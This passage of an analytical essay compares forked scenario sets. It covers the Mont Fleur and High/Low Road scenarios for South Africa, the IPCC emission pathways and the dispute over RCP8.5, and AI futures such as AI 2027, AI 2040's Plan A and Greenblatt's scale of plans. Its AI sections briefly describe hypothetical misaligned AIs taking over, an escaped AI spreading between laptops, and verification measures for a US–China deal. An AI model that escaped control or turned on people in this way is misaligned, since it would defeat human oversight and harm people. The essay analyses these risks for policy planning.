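Ostrich resembles the Low Road and Flamingos resembles the High Road. Lame Duck and Icarus have no equivalent in Sunter's pair, because both begin with the negotiated settlement he was asking for.

In Lame Duck, the parties protect themselves with minority vetoes and with sunset clauses, which phase out the old system. These are meant to reassure people who fear majority rule. But a coalition that needs everyone's agreement makes weak decisions, and even if it is effective, the long transition leaves investors unsure what kind of government will follow.

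In Icarus, an elected government tries to make up for apartheid at once through public spending, food subsidies and price controls. Living standards rise for a year or two, but then the budget deficit goes well above 10 percent, prices soar, the currency falls, and the poor end up worse off than before. The team drew on Latin American cases and quoted a Nicaraguan minister who admitted that her government had believed it could do more than was possible.

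Sunter's High Road required an open economy and small government as well as a settlement, but neither of his scenarios covered a settlement followed by bad government. In the invented figures above, a settlement happens 70 percent of the time and Flamingos only 34 percent. Anyone who equated a settlement with the High Road would expect success about twice as often as it happens in those figures.

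Lame Duck and Icarus also come from going too far, and the Mont Fleur team admitted it could not say exactly where either one began. A settlement required some compromises, and Flamingos could not take off without substantial social spending, but too much compromise would lead to Lame Duck and too much spending to Icarus. Someone drafting a constitution or a budget has to decide how far to go, not just which of two roads to take.

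### What happened after 1994

South Africa held its first elections open to all races in April 1994, and the ANC then led a government of national unity. Both sets of scenarios had described a negotiated route to democracy as possible when many people expected disaster. *Competing Paradigms* (le Roux, 2000) showed that they did less well on the economy.

| | Hopeful scenario | Le Roux's account in 2000 |
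|---|---|---|
| Growth | High Road: nearly 10% a year; Flamingos: close to 5% on average | The economy is "in the doldrums" |
| Budget | Flamingos: strict discipline | Deficit target of 3% met, down from about 6% |
| Investment | Flamingos: grows as business gains confidence | The expected new investment has not come |
| Social provision | Flamingos: well-targeted and increasing | Wide delivery of water and electricity, and about half of a promised million houses |

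South Africa had avoided both Ostrich and Icarus. The transition involved compromises, but le Roux does not describe a paralysed government like the one in Lame Duck. The answers to the three questions were arguably all "yes", yet the growth described in Flamingos had not arrived. The Mont Fleur team had treated sound policies as enough for take-off, at least in a reasonably friendly world economy, so none of its four scenarios included a government that controls its budget and still gets little growth.

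AIDS also had a larger effect than either set of scenarios allowed for. Both teams mentioned the disease, but neither based a scenario on it. By 2000, le Roux reported, 20 to 25 percent of Black women attending prenatal clinics in some areas of KwaZulu-Natal had HIV, and some demographers expected life expectancy to fall from about 60 to the 40s.

The people behind both exercises later filled gaps in them. In 1996 Sunter concluded that the country was on the High Road but had reached an economic fork in it, in effect conceding that one branch point was not enough. Le Roux ran a new exercise with businessmen and academics that produced three scenarios. In one, "crony capitalism", the government keeps its budget discipline and promotes a Black business class, but growth never stays much above 3 percent and the country is in turmoil within a decade. The businessmen had favoured this approach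 at the outset, and its problems emerged only when the group tried to tell it as a coherent story.

### Did either exercise change decisions?

The best testimony for the High Road's influence comes from Roelf Meyer, who was deputy minister of law and order in 1986 and later led the government's negotiators. He told Ilbury that the scenarios were among the most important causes of his "paradigm shift", and that they had prepared decision-makers before the leadership changed in 1989. Meyer's account has some weight because he was on the side that had to give up power. But he was speaking almost forty years later, to Sunter's co-author, and Sunter consistently denied that the exercise had triggered the transition.

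The timing doesn't show whether the scenarios influenced policy. President F.W. de Klerk announced the move to negotiations in February 1990, more than three years after the reported cabinet briefing. In the meantime the government faced American sanctions, heavy foreign debt, a huge mineworkers' strike and a sharp rise in political killings. Any of these could have changed ministers' minds without the briefing. The demand for Sunter's talks could also mean that people were already looking for a way out. De Klerk recalled the scenarios in a 2004 speech, but to illustrate how hard it is to predict the future.

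The most quoted evidence for Mont Fleur is de Klerk's reported remark after hearing about the team's work, "I am not an Ostrich." It shows that he knew of the image and disliked it, but he had opened the negotiations two years earlier. Global Business Network adds that at least one party, which it doesn't name, rethought its approach to the negotiations.

The link to economic policy looks stronger, because Manuel, who had helped write the warning about Icarus, became finance minister in 1996, and the government was much more careful with money than many people had expected. But le Roux, who had convened the exercise, says a currency collapse shocked the government into that year's strict budget programme. Manuel might also have reached the same view without Mont Fleur, since Kahane concedes that the ideas in the scenarios were not new.

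Galer describes a study commissioned by the United Nations Development Programme. The researchers, who relied mainly on interviews with participants, concluded that one could call Mont Fleur "a spectacular success". They also suggested that such forums were typical of South Africa at the time. If so, it is hard to separate the effect of one forum from the effects of dozens of others. Galer left the question of influence open. Neither his account nor Ilbury's includes a cabinet minute or party document from the time that recorded a change of position after a presentation, which would be stronger evidence than interviews.

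Sceptics dispute whether the influence was good. Galer quotes Patrick Bond, who complained in 1993 that scenario exercises reflected a wish for "a deal" rather than "good analysis" and avoided the hardest problems. The economic historian Sampie Terreblanche saw the corporate scenarios as part of an effort to keep business powerful after apartheid, partly by stressing the dangers of rapid social spending. Ashwin Desai held that the resulting policies left the poorest 40 percent of households worse off. But in the Flamingos scenario, the incomes of the poor were to grow by 6 to 9 percent a year.

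Anglo American certainly had interests to protect. Hammond et al. (2017), in *Anglo American Corporation and the South African state*, read its annual reports from 1917 to 1975 and judged that its relationship with the state was mainly symbiotic and that its liberal image helped it keep attracting investment. That period ends before the scenarios, so the study bears on the company's motives but not on the scenarios' effect. The charge fits Mont Fleur less well, because left-wing economists helped write its warning about spending. Critics who blame the scenarios for the ANC's turn towards the market assume, as admirers do, that the scenarios worked, and neither group has the evidence to show it.

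### Persuading people and helping them plan

In 1986 the government had not yet accepted that it must negotiate with the ANC, and a story with two roads suited the case for negotiating. Meyer remembered its appeal as the contrast between a way "out of this mess" and more of the same. A third or fourth road might have given ministers a comfortable compromise. Detail and a large audience were not enough to make a scenario memorable. The financial companies Nedcor and Old Mutual presented a more rigorous pair, "Business as Usual" and "Change of Gears", to over 45,000 people in 1991 and 1992, but Galer found it less well known among professional planners than the High Road and Low Road.

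Sunter's two scenarios do worst on two of the four questions for any forked scenario, because they leave out possible outcomes and treat many decisions as one. They do better on the question of which policy options an audience infers, because Sunter said openly which road he wanted and why. People who disagreed with him knew they were hearing a company with a stake in the result argue for negotiation.

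When the Mont Fleur team met, most of its members already accepted a negotiated democracy and needed to know how it could go wrong. They agreed on what to avoid but not on where the country should end up. Some hoped that Flamingos would prepare the way for socialism, others for a freer market. The scenarios were not neutral. Like the High Road and the Low Road, they set an attractive future against a warning, though here there were three warnings. Unlike the Low Road, two of these were addressed to people who had already chosen to negotiate. Inkatha, which dissented from much of the emerging settlement, had no part in writing any of them.

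## High and low emission pathways in climate science

Climate scientists who write about future emissions have tried to describe several futures without indicating which is most likely or which governments should choose, whereas Clem Sunter told South Africans which road to take. Many readers still came to treat the future with the highest emissions as the expected one.

An emission pathway gives the amounts of carbon dioxide and other greenhouse gases that people release each year, usually up to 2100. Researchers feed these amounts into climate models, which calculate the resulting warming.

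### Forty scenarios without probabilities

In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, published 40 emission scenarios. The writing team began with four storylines about population, economic growth and technology, and used six computer models to turn them into numbers. A single storyline could lead to very different emissions depending on the energy sources used. In A1, for example, economies with much the same growth in population and income could rely on coal, on oil and gas, on non-fossil energy, or on a balance of all of them.

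The IPCC's *Narrative Scenarios and Storylines* explains that the team chose an even number of storylines to help avoid the impression of a central or most likely case. The team wanted more than two, according to the IPCC's *Narrative Storylines and Scenario Quantifications*, to help show that the future depends on many different underlying dynamics.

The team gave no probabilities because it thought the future was inherently unpredictable and expected people to disagree about which storyline was more likely. It also warned readers not to work out probabilities by counting scenarios. The count depends on which scenarios the modellers decided to run. For example, 13 of the 40 explored variations in energy technology. If 10 of the 40 ended with low emissions, that would not mean low emissions had a 25 percent chance.

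Some of the wording worked against this caution. The IPCC's *Emissions Scenarios* treats the four futures as "equally possible", which is easy to misread as equally probable. In the IPCC's *Summary and Conclusions*, the team said it had no view on how probable or desirable the scenarios were, but admitted that individuals and interest groups who saw the drafts did.

The scenarios left out disasters such as a worldwide economic breakdown and, under the team's terms of reference, any new policy aimed specifically at the climate. They therefore varied many conditions in the world but not the choice governments were debating, which was whether to adopt such policies. *AI 2027* has nearly the reverse gap, since its endings vary the choice to race or slow down but not the difficulty of alignment.

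### The dispute of 2001

In May 2001 the climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected that the emission scenarios had no probabilities. In *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (Schneider 2001), he argued that the world must assess how likely global warming is before it can combat it. He later compared a scenario without a probability to the statement that a meteorite could destroy the Earth, which is no use to policymakers without the odds.

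Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), who had worked on the scenarios, replied in July with *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*. They wanted researchers to study all the potential outcomes instead of guessing which was most likely. They thought assigning probabilities to human choices would mislead people.

The IPCC (2007) later summarised both positions. Schneider's was that if experts don't supply probabilities, decision-makers will inevitably supply their own, without the techniques experts use to control known biases. The other was that experts don't know, or don't agree on, how the whole system works, so a precise probability would hide how little they know.

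Evidence for Schneider's prediction appeared within weeks. *Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2019) recounts that Wigley and Raper needed weights for the IPCC's scenarios to estimate the likely range of warming, so they assumed that all the scenarios were equally likely. They were climate scientists who knew that the IPCC had given no probabilities, yet they made the same assumption that people with much less expertise make in experiments when given a list of outcomes.

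Much of the disagreement depends on who is using the scenarios. An engineer designing a sea wall can't choose the world's emissions, so she needs some idea of how likely each pathway is. Governments negotiating a climate treaty are partly choosing the pathway, so they mainly need to know what would follow from each choice. A forecast of their own decision is of little help to them, and could do harm if a high probability of failure led them to give up. Schneider's argument is therefore stronger for the engineer, and Grubler and Nakicenovic's is stronger for the negotiators. But even the negotiators need probabilities for what they don't control, including how strongly the climate responds and whether other countries keep their promises.

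### How four pathways became two

The next generation of pathways, the four Representative Concentration Pathways (RCP2.6, RCP4.5, RCP6.0 and RCP8.5), appeared in 2011, again without probabilities. The number in each name is the radiative forcing in 2100 in watts per square metre, which is roughly the extra energy the planet is taking in.

In the IPCC's 2013 summary of the physical science, the main charts plot temperature and sea level over the century for only two of the four emissions pathways, the highest (RCP8.5, in red) and the lowest (RCP2.6, in blue). The two middle pathways appear beside these charts as bars showing averages for the century's last decades. The maps of future temperature and rainfall also compare only the highest and lowest pathways. A table and a chart of total emissions include all four, but a reader who skims the pictures sees mainly the two extremes.

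Researchers have practical reasons for concentrating on the extremes. Large climate models need a lot of computing power, and Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, explain that this strictly limits how many scenarios modelling groups can run. The climate also varies naturally from year to year, so the effect of emissions is easiest to see when the pathways are far apart. A chart with four overlapping bands of uncertainty would also be hard to read.

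The two extremes cause problems when someone uses them to estimate a risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the engineer's sea wall has a 40 percent chance of being too low on a high-emission pathway, 8 percent on a middle one and 2 percent on a low one. The overall chance is the average of these figures, weighted by how likely she thinks each pathway is.

| What the engineer assumes | High | Middle | Low | Chance that the wall is too low |
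|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two pathways, equally likely | 50% | not considered | 50% | 21% |
| Three pathways, equally likely | 33% | 33% | 33% | 17% |
| Three pathways, the middle one most likely | 5% | 75% | 20% | 8% |

Leaving out the middle pathway makes the risk look more than twice as large as in the last row. In that row, the high pathway still accounts for about a quarter of the risk, so it would also be a mistake to ignore it because it is unlikely.

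### How the highest pathway became "business as usual"

RCP2.6 requires governments to cut emissions sharply. A reader who sees only RCP2.6 and RCP8.5 could easily assume that RCP8.5 shows what happens if governments adopt no new climate policies. The IPCC's writing team had tried to prevent this kind of reading in 2000, when it called a single "business-as-usual" scenario "neither desirable nor possible".

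According to the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2021), researchers developed RCP8.5 as a high-emissions scenario, but scientific and popular writing widely described it as "business as usual". Scientific American reported that climate studies often used the phrase, so the label did not come only from journalists misreading careful research. If a study estimates damage to harvests under RCP8.5, calling the scenario "business as usual" presents an estimate for an extreme case as a forecast of what will happen without new policies.

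In January 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters criticised the label in a *Nature* commentary, "Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading". The cost of renewable energy had fallen, countries had begun to adopt climate policies, and recent emissions did not suggest such a high path. One worry was that the label could make targets such as those of the Paris Agreement look less achievable than they are. Hausfather had argued a month earlier that continuing as usual would probably lead to about 3 °C of warming.

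Michael Mann, another climate scientist, disagreed the day the commentary came out. *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (Mann, 2020) contrasts Hausfather's 3 °C with the 3 to 5 °C that people typically cite from IPCC projections. In *BAU wow wow*, a post on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate, Gavin (2020) did not object to dropping the phrase "business as usual", which the latest IPCC report had already suggested, but found that outcome "just not very substantive".

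Schwalm and colleagues defended RCP8.5 later that year, arguing that it tracked cumulative carbon dioxide emissions. This is weaker support than it sounds, because pathways differ little in their early years. By the same method, two lower pathways from a newer set matched near-term emissions much better than the highest one.

A better defence is that planners need a high scenario even if it is unlikely. Ho and colleagues point out that flood protection is often designed to fail no more than about once in a hundred years, so its design depends heavily on the worst plausible rise in sea level, which may depend on very high emissions. Leaving out the highest scenarios would make such protection look safer than it is. High warming could also occur with lower emissions if the climate is more sensitive than expected or if warmer land and oceans absorb less carbon. People can therefore still use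 a study based on RCP8.5 to learn what a very hot world would be like, even after the pathway itself has become unlikely.

This defence justifies using RCP8.5 but not calling it business as usual. Hausfather and Peters could be right about the label, and the engineers could also be right to keep testing their walls against the pathway.

### What experts thought the chances were

In three studies in 2016 and 2017, Ho and colleagues asked experts for the missing probabilities. They split the range of possible emissions in 2100 into six intervals and asked the experts to compare them two at a time, judging which was more likely and by how much. They didn't ask directly how likely each interval was, partly because the answers can depend on how the questioner divides up the possibilities. Six intervals make 15 pairs, more than enough to work out a full distribution and to check whether an expert's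 answers contradict one another.

In the first study, each expert saw one of three versions, which placed the boundaries differently. The experts' median estimates showed no statistically significant difference between versions. This is encouraging for the method, but the analysis included only 38 experts across the three groups, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

Across the three studies, 66 experts assessed a baseline future with mild climate policy at best. The table compares their median estimates with the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), the five storylines that succeeded the RCPs. SSP5, which has the heaviest fossil fuel use, leads to about the same forcing as RCP8.5.

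| Storyline | Emissions in 2100 (billion tonnes of CO₂ a year) | Experts whose median fell in that range |
|---|---|---|
| SSP1 | 22–49 | 24% |
| SSP4 | 34–44 | 11% |
| SSP2 | 64–75 | 21% |
| SSP3 | 76–130 | 21% |
| SSP5 | 104–115 | 5% |

The ranges overlap and leave gaps, so the shares don't add up to 100 percent. Only three of the 66 experts put their median in the SSP5 range, and none put it above 115. Most experts did not regard all levels of emissions as equally likely.

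The 5 percent is a share of experts, though, not the probability of SSP5. An expert whose median is far below the SSP5 range can still think very high emissions are a real possibility. In the first study, the typical median was 54 billion tonnes, and the typical expert's middle 50 percent range was about 58 billion tonnes wide. An expert with those values and a roughly bell-shaped distribution would see about a 13 percent chance of emissions above 104 billion tonnes, the bottom of the SSP5 range. That chance is too low to make SSP5 the default scenario, but flood planners should still take it into account.

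The survey also gave some support to the other side of the 2001 dispute. A few experts refused to fill it in because they thought probabilities for scenarios were problematic, and those who took part disagreed widely. Six computer models in a separate study had a median of 87 billion tonnes, against 58 billion for the experts, and one model's median was higher than every expert's. Ho and colleagues suggest that the experts may have shared some group-think, or that the models' range may have been too wide because the modellers treated population and economic growth as unrelated. Srikrishnan, Guan and colleagues (2019), in *Highest CO2 Emissions Scenarios Are Extreme Given Observations and Expert Judgements*, combined both kinds of evidence and reached the conclusion in their title.

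Another survey, *Perceptions of carbon dioxide emission reductions and future warming among climate experts* (Wynes, Davis and colleagues), asked 211 IPCC authors about the results of emissions rather than the pathways. The median respondent expected warming to peak at 2.7 °C by 2100, and 58 percent gave at least even odds to 3 °C or more. Yet most also expected the world to reach net zero carbon dioxide emissions by a date that corresponds to less than 2 °C in the IPCC's scenarios. The respondents may have doubted the scenarios or understood the questions differently, but experts' answers evidently need to be checked against each other before anyone relies on them.

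Authors who thought 3 °C likely also tended to believe that their colleagues thought so (a correlation of 0.72). This adds to Schneider's worry, because when nobody publishes probabilities, people supply their own and may not notice that others are using different ones.

### The new high end

The scenarios for the next round of climate modelling came out in April 2026. Van Vuuren and colleagues describe seven, from "Very Low" to "High", and judge that the emissions in SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, have become implausible. The High scenario has the highest emissions they consider plausible if governments roll back current policies. Emissions across the seven scenarios range from well below zero in 2100, with people removing more carbon dioxide than they release, to about a third above today's level.

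The low end has also moved, because emissions did not fall in the 2020s as many of the older low pathways required. The World Climate Research Programme's *cmip7 scenarios explainer* gives a preliminary estimate in which warming no longer stays below 1.5 °C even in the lowest scenario. In the highest scenario, warming could still exceed 4 °C by 2100, since the climate's response is uncertain. The Dutch environmental agency PBL saw no reason to change national planning, and its *New Global Climate Scenarios* (2026) advises that both ends of the existing Dutch climate scenarios remain possible.

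Van Vuuren and colleagues still give no probabilities, because any method of estimating them needs subjective judgments that researchers don't widely share. But they define a plausible scenario as one with a "non-negligible likelihood", so calling SSP5-8.5 implausible is a rough probability judgment. They also expect people to consider the extreme scenarios less likely than those in the middle. This is a sensible compromise between the two sides of 2001, because saying which scenarios are less likely prevents the worst misreading, that all seven are equally likely, without claiming to know precise probabilities.

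Donald Trump responded to the change by posting that the UN's top climate committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" (quoted in Hausfather, Peters and Forster, 2026). The IPCC had not offered RCP8.5 as a prediction, and the new set of scenarios came from a modelling project, not the IPCC. But after years of hearing RCP8.5 called business as usual, members of the public could reasonably have taken it for a prediction.

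### What carries over to stories with two endings

The climate case shows that a disclaimer can fail even with expert readers. The IPCC repeated its warnings, chose four storylines partly to prevent misreadings, and wrote for people who work with uncertainty professionally. Some of them still assumed equal probabilities, and many others adopted a label that the IPCC had rejected. The boxes in *AI 2027* are probably no more effective, since its readers are less specialised.

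Readers could also come to treat "Race" as they did RCP8.5, as what happens if nobody intervenes rather than as one detailed bad outcome. That reading would misrepresent *AI 2027* less than it did RCP8.5, because *AI 2027* does describe the race ending as more plausible. *AI 2027* also calls itself a forecast, so it would be fairer to judge it later by whether it came true than to judge the IPCC's scenarios that way.

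The comparison is weaker for outcomes that the story leaves out. An emission pathway is an input to a model, and many different stories can produce the same numbers. Given results for a high and a low pathway, a reader can make a fair guess about one halfway between them. Readers of *AI 2027* can't fill in missing outcomes this way, because a war over Taiwan or a small group seizing power doesn't lie halfway between human control and extinction. The events are also the point of the story, so replacing them would make it a different scenario.

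No single vote or other decision determines which emission pathway the world follows. Emissions depend on decisions that governments, companies and households make over decades, and a country that cuts too little one year can cut more the next. Later cuts can't fully make up for the delay, because much of the carbon dioxide already emitted stays in the air.

The 2026 set nevertheless contains two forks. High-to-Low follows roughly the same path as High until the second half of the century, then falls to net zero carbon dioxide by 2100. Medium-to-Low follows Medium until 2040, then declines more gradually. Researchers can compare High with High-to-Low to see what late but drastic cuts would achieve, because emissions are nearly the same before the fork and the main difference afterwards is how sharply the world cuts them. The endings of *AI 2027* don't allow such a clean comparison, because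 they differ in much more than the vote.

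## Scenario sets with more than two paths

Since 2025, writers on AI have also described more than two possible futures. *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 by AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, presents one long story as its recommendation, alongside four other plans that the US government might follow.

### The five plans in AI 2040

In the story, AI is the main issue in the 2028 US presidential election, and the winner has to decide what to do about it. Daniel Kokotajlo described the options in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview recorded in July.

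| Plan | What the United States does about AI | What it does about China |
|---|---|---|
| A, coordinated slowdown | Bans very fast, AI-driven AI research and opens its companies' research to view | Makes a deal that each country can check |
| B, fight China | Spends its lead on safety | Sabotages Chinese AI to gain more time |
| C, burn the lead | Adds modest rules that cost a few months at most | Races and tries to stay ahead |
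| D, default | Lets companies go as fast as they can | Races |
| S, shut it all down | Stops development | Makes a deal to stop |

By these definitions, the race ending of *AI 2027* follows Plan D. The slowdown ending begins as Plan C, because OpenBrain spends its lead on safety, and turns into Plan B once American cyberattacks hold DeepCent back. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz similarly describes Plan C as "roughly the AI 2027 scenario" in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. Readers of *AI 2027* could not choose Plan A or Plan S, the two that would end the race with China.

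A president could also follow several plans in turn. Kokotajlo points out that B, C and D can each serve as the fallback if talks with China fail. In the short stories his team wrote for those plans, each one follows failed talks in which the United States refused to let China check American compliance. Inspections therefore look like the deciding issue, although China might also reject a deal that allowed them.

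Plan A could turn into Plan S. Nate Soares of MIRI, whom Mowshowitz quotes, doubts that Plan A would work as written but thinks the attempt might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to shut down AI development.

In about four of the team's roughly 100 tabletop games, countries raced until a dangerous AI escaped, then agreed to shut down most data centres and start again slowly and openly. These games began like Plan D and ended close to Plan A, except that by then the escaped AI was moving between people's laptops and the United States or China had a small secret project. The players ran out of time before anyone could see who would win.

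### What Plan A involves

The deal starts with chips. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so the two governments could jointly control the supply of new ones. They would find existing chips through customer records and by looking for large data centres, which use too much electricity to hide easily. Astral Codex Ten reports the team's estimate that the governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. Each country would then let the other inspect the data centres that hold its chips.

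In 2029, AI development pauses for about six months while the two countries set up the inspections, then continues cautiously. Companies publish how they train their systems so that outsiders can spot dangerous methods and hidden loyalties, and so that rivals can catch up. Development stops again in the mid-2030s, once AIs match the best human experts. Huge numbers of these AIs then work on alignment inside guarded data centres. Superintelligence follows in 2040, but the plan allows the pause to continue until alignment is solved.

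This is slow only compared with an AI-driven race, which in the story would have produced superintelligence in 2030. The authors expect growth to speed up until economies double in size every year, and only 8 percent of Americans to have paid work by 2036–37.

Waiting is also dangerous, because countries keep building chips while the deal lasts. If it collapsed, according to Kokotajlo, the race would restart with perhaps ten or even a hundred times as much computing power and go faster than before. The authors would therefore put new data centres where the rival country could destroy them, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Kokotajlo expects a lot of squabbling over who gets to destroy what, and thinks this could plausibly prevent a good agreement.

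The team also has to explain why it wants roughly a decade and not 30 years or more. Scott Alexander's main reason is that arms control agreements break down. The START treaties between the United States and Russia lasted a few decades, but the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. The team also calculates that a secret project using the missing 1.5 percent of chips would need somewhat more than a decade to become dangerous. As chips and algorithms improve, small groups will eventually be able to train systems that now require a data centre the size of a city.

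The risk of a breakdown matters more if such deals break down often. The table assumes the same chance of a breakdown each year, and that number is invented.

| Chance of collapse each year | Deal lasts 10 years | Deal lasts 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 74% |
| 3% | 74% | 40% |
| 5% | 60% | 21% |
| 10% | 35% | 4% |

Someone who expects a 1 percent yearly risk can be as confident in a 30-year shutdown as someone who expects 3 percent can be in a 10-year slowdown. Kokotajlo accepts this sort of reasoning and says that evidence that deals can stay stable for decades would be a strong argument for something much more like Plan S. A president can choose between the two plans, but the stability of a deal is largely outside the president's control because it also depends on future governments in both countries.

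### How much of the story is advice

*AI 2027* explains that its slowdown ending is not a recommendation. *AI 2040* is a recommendation, but it does not recommend most of the events it depicts. Kokotajlo says readers should treat everything except the main policies, which his team lists in a supplement, as a prediction of what would follow. Alexander says that America makes only good choices in the story, while every other country behaves as the team thinks it really would, including by trying to thwart America.

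This is close to the distinction between acts and states. American policy is the act, and other governments' responses help determine its outcome. *AI 2027* has no rule this clear.

The rule doesn't settle every case. In *AI 2040*, the United States pays its citizens a share of the wealth from AI and later sends smaller payments to people abroad. Kokotajlo recommends the payments, but he would give foreigners more, and eventually as much as Americans. The smaller sum is his guess at what Americans would agree to. Someone who read the story as a policy programme would wrongly conclude that he prefers the smaller sum.

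Richard Ngo, who helped critique the plan while the team was writing it, called the result an optimistic forecast and objected that it was hard to tell the aims from the concessions to realism. Mowshowitz reports that many readers had this difficulty. Kokotajlo admits that the team knew about the problem before publication and could have been clearer. Calling the whole story a recommendation prevents the mistake people made about the slowdown ending, but readers still need to know which events the team recommends.

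### The chances of success

The authors put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5 to 20 percent, according to 80,000 Hours, and Kokotajlo sees about a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even if it does. These figures imply a 4 to 17 percent chance that governments adopt such a plan and avoid total catastrophe (0.05 × 0.85 and 0.20 × 0.85).

A plan can be worth recommending even if it probably won't happen. Kokotajlo thinks AIs would probably turn on people under current conditions. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of catastrophe is 15 percent under Plan A and 60 percent on every other path. If Plan A has a 5 percent chance of happening, the overall chance of catastrophe is 0.05 × 15 + 0.95 × 60, or about 58 percent. Raising the chance of Plan A to 20 percent lowers the overall risk to 51 percent, a drop of about 7 percentage points, even though Plan A still has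 an 80 percent chance of not happening.

The team has some weak evidence for its view that Plan A would help. In about 10 of its tabletop exercises, the players started from an informal agreement between the United States and China to try something like Plan A, and these games went much better on average than the others. These games aren't evidence of how likely such an agreement is, since the organisers assumed it. A few still ended badly. In one that Kokotajlo recalled, the AIs were aligned, but the US president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping.

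*AI 2040* also includes a short branch in which the slowdown fails because regulators approve a dangerous AI that they wrongly believe is safe. Kokotajlo considers this the most likely way for Plan A to fail, especially in its early years. *AI 2027* does not include a failed slowdown.

### Greenblatt's scale of plans

Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, and the *ai 2040 plan a thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum lists him as one of six authors for *AI 2040*. In 2025 he sorted possible plans by how much political will there is to deal with misalignment, and how much time for safety work that allows. The most political will might allow ten years, and successively lower levels might allow one to three years, two to nine months, and hardly any time.

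On this scale, people can ask not only whether to slow down, but how much time they could get and what each extra year would be worth. In the earlier illustration, alignment was too hard in 65 percent of cases, with or without a few months of delay. A longer delay might be enough in some of those cases. The table divides them up, again with invented numbers.

| Time for safety work | Cases that this much time adds | Total chance that alignment works |
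|---|---|---|
| Less than two months | 20% | 20% |
| Two to nine months | 15% | 35% |
| One to three years | 15% | 50% |
| About ten years | 25% | 75% |
| Longer, or never | 25% | |

The two endings of *AI 2027* correspond to the first two rows, since superintelligence comes about four months later in the slowdown ending. On these numbers, a vote by OpenBrain's committee could add 15 percentage points, while another 40 would depend on governments. For a reader who thinks a few months would not be enough, Greenblatt's scale gives a reason to want a longer delay, whereas *AI 2027* could read as an argument that slowing down is pointless.

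A scale also makes partial success easier to see. Someone who thinks a ten-year deal is impossible can still argue for a two-year one. Greenblatt, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks that Plan A would hold up fairly well if it were implemented only partly or less well, and that verification and strong transparency would achieve a lot even without the rest of the plan.

The tabletop exercises include a counterexample. Roughly twice, players who began with an informal deal restricted computing power but didn't require companies to open up their research. They kept tightening the limits, and few people had access to AIs they could study. After a couple of years, they had learned little more about alignment. A new US administration then lifted the restrictions, and misaligned AIs took over. This agrees with Greenblatt's view that transparency is part of the core, but it also means that two plans can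 provide the same amount of time and have very different chances of success.

The scale also leaves out some risks. A plan could give researchers ten years and still let a small group use aligned AIs to take power. Kokotajlo argues that a slowdown also helps with this risk, because a six-month lead matters much less when AI is not rapidly improving itself. But the time needed to reduce this risk may differ from the time researchers need.

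### Ten endings from five scenarios

Greenblatt's plans differ in how hard people try to gain time, while the five scenarios in Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* differ mainly in what kind of technology people have to deal with. The scenarios vary in whether AI-run research produces rapid progress or progress levels off, and in whether a single developer dominates or several compete. These two variables give only four combinations, so they describe the five scenarios but can't have generated them.

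The team listed 25 factors that could affect important decisions, then chose nine that were as independent of each other as possible. They turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold, or whether a method exists that reliably aligns AIs too capable for people to supervise. The nine questions give 2⁹, or 512, combinations of answers.

The team then removed combinations that it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. The Centre for Future Generations describes four of these exclusions. One rules out an arms race without automated AI research, because the team thought governments wouldn't otherwise give AI such high priority. Applying all four in full would leave 210 combinations. The team narrowed these to about ten by grouping similar futures and judging which ones policymakers most needed to see. It had expected about ten to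 cover enough ground without overwhelming readers.

The team left out futures in which companies release powerful models that anyone can modify and no large-scale misuse follows. It says it thought the misuse cases were more relevant to policy, and that it didn't consider the omitted futures unlikely. This is a reasonable way to prepare for trouble, but a reader might conclude that releasing such models always leads to disaster.

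Yes-or-no questions also hide intermediate cases. The question about an AI safety agreement counts only agreements that include at least 20 countries or regions, among them the United States, China and the European Union. A deal between the United States and China alone, which is how Plan A begins, would count as no agreement.

Each of the five scenarios splits into two endings. In "Plateau", progress slows in 2026 and a leading company, FrontierAI, bets on a final training run with five times more computing power than any public model has used. In one ending, "A bright winter", the new system is only modestly better. Investors panic, but AI remains useful and people have time to adapt. In the other, "Decentralised mayhem", the training run succeeds and a competitor soon releases a comparable model for anyone to download. A research group breaks that model's safeguards without making it less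 capable, and hackers use altered versions to attack companies and city governments.

The scenario again contains a hopeful and a dark ending, but they branch on a state of the world. FrontierAI can decide to attempt the training run, but not whether it works. Someone who read only "Plateau" might wish for the run to fail, but nobody can adopt that as a policy. The choices that could have prevented the mayhem come later, when governments decline to restrict the release of such models and few people act on the competitor's warnings. Because the scenario has no ending in which FrontierAI succeeds and governments respond well, readers can't separate the damage caused by the technology from the damage caused by the response.

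The scenario "Big AI", in which a few companies come to dominate, divides less clearly into a good and a bad ending. In one ending, AI workers produce growth at the expense of human labour and ethics. In the other, a handful of companies become too powerful for governments to challenge. One ending is worse, but most people wouldn't hope for either.

A fork inside one of five scenarios is less misleading than the fork in *AI 2027*, because the other four scenarios show that other things matter too. But this only helps people who read more than one scenario. An official who reads only "Plateau" to prepare for a meeting will see just two futures, a good one and a bad one.

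### Five futures for the British government

In the British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), there are five scenarios for three rates of progress.

| Progress in AI by 2030 | Calmer version | More disruptive version |
|---|---|---|
| Slows | Slow Burn: little adoption, and security measures contain most harms | Open Frontier: wide adoption, and many harms are hard to contain |
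| Continues | Augmented Growth: new jobs and an economic boom | Transformation Economy: widespread job losses, and most profits go abroad |
| Takes off | None | Take-Off: misaligned systems, and a race in which safety comes second |

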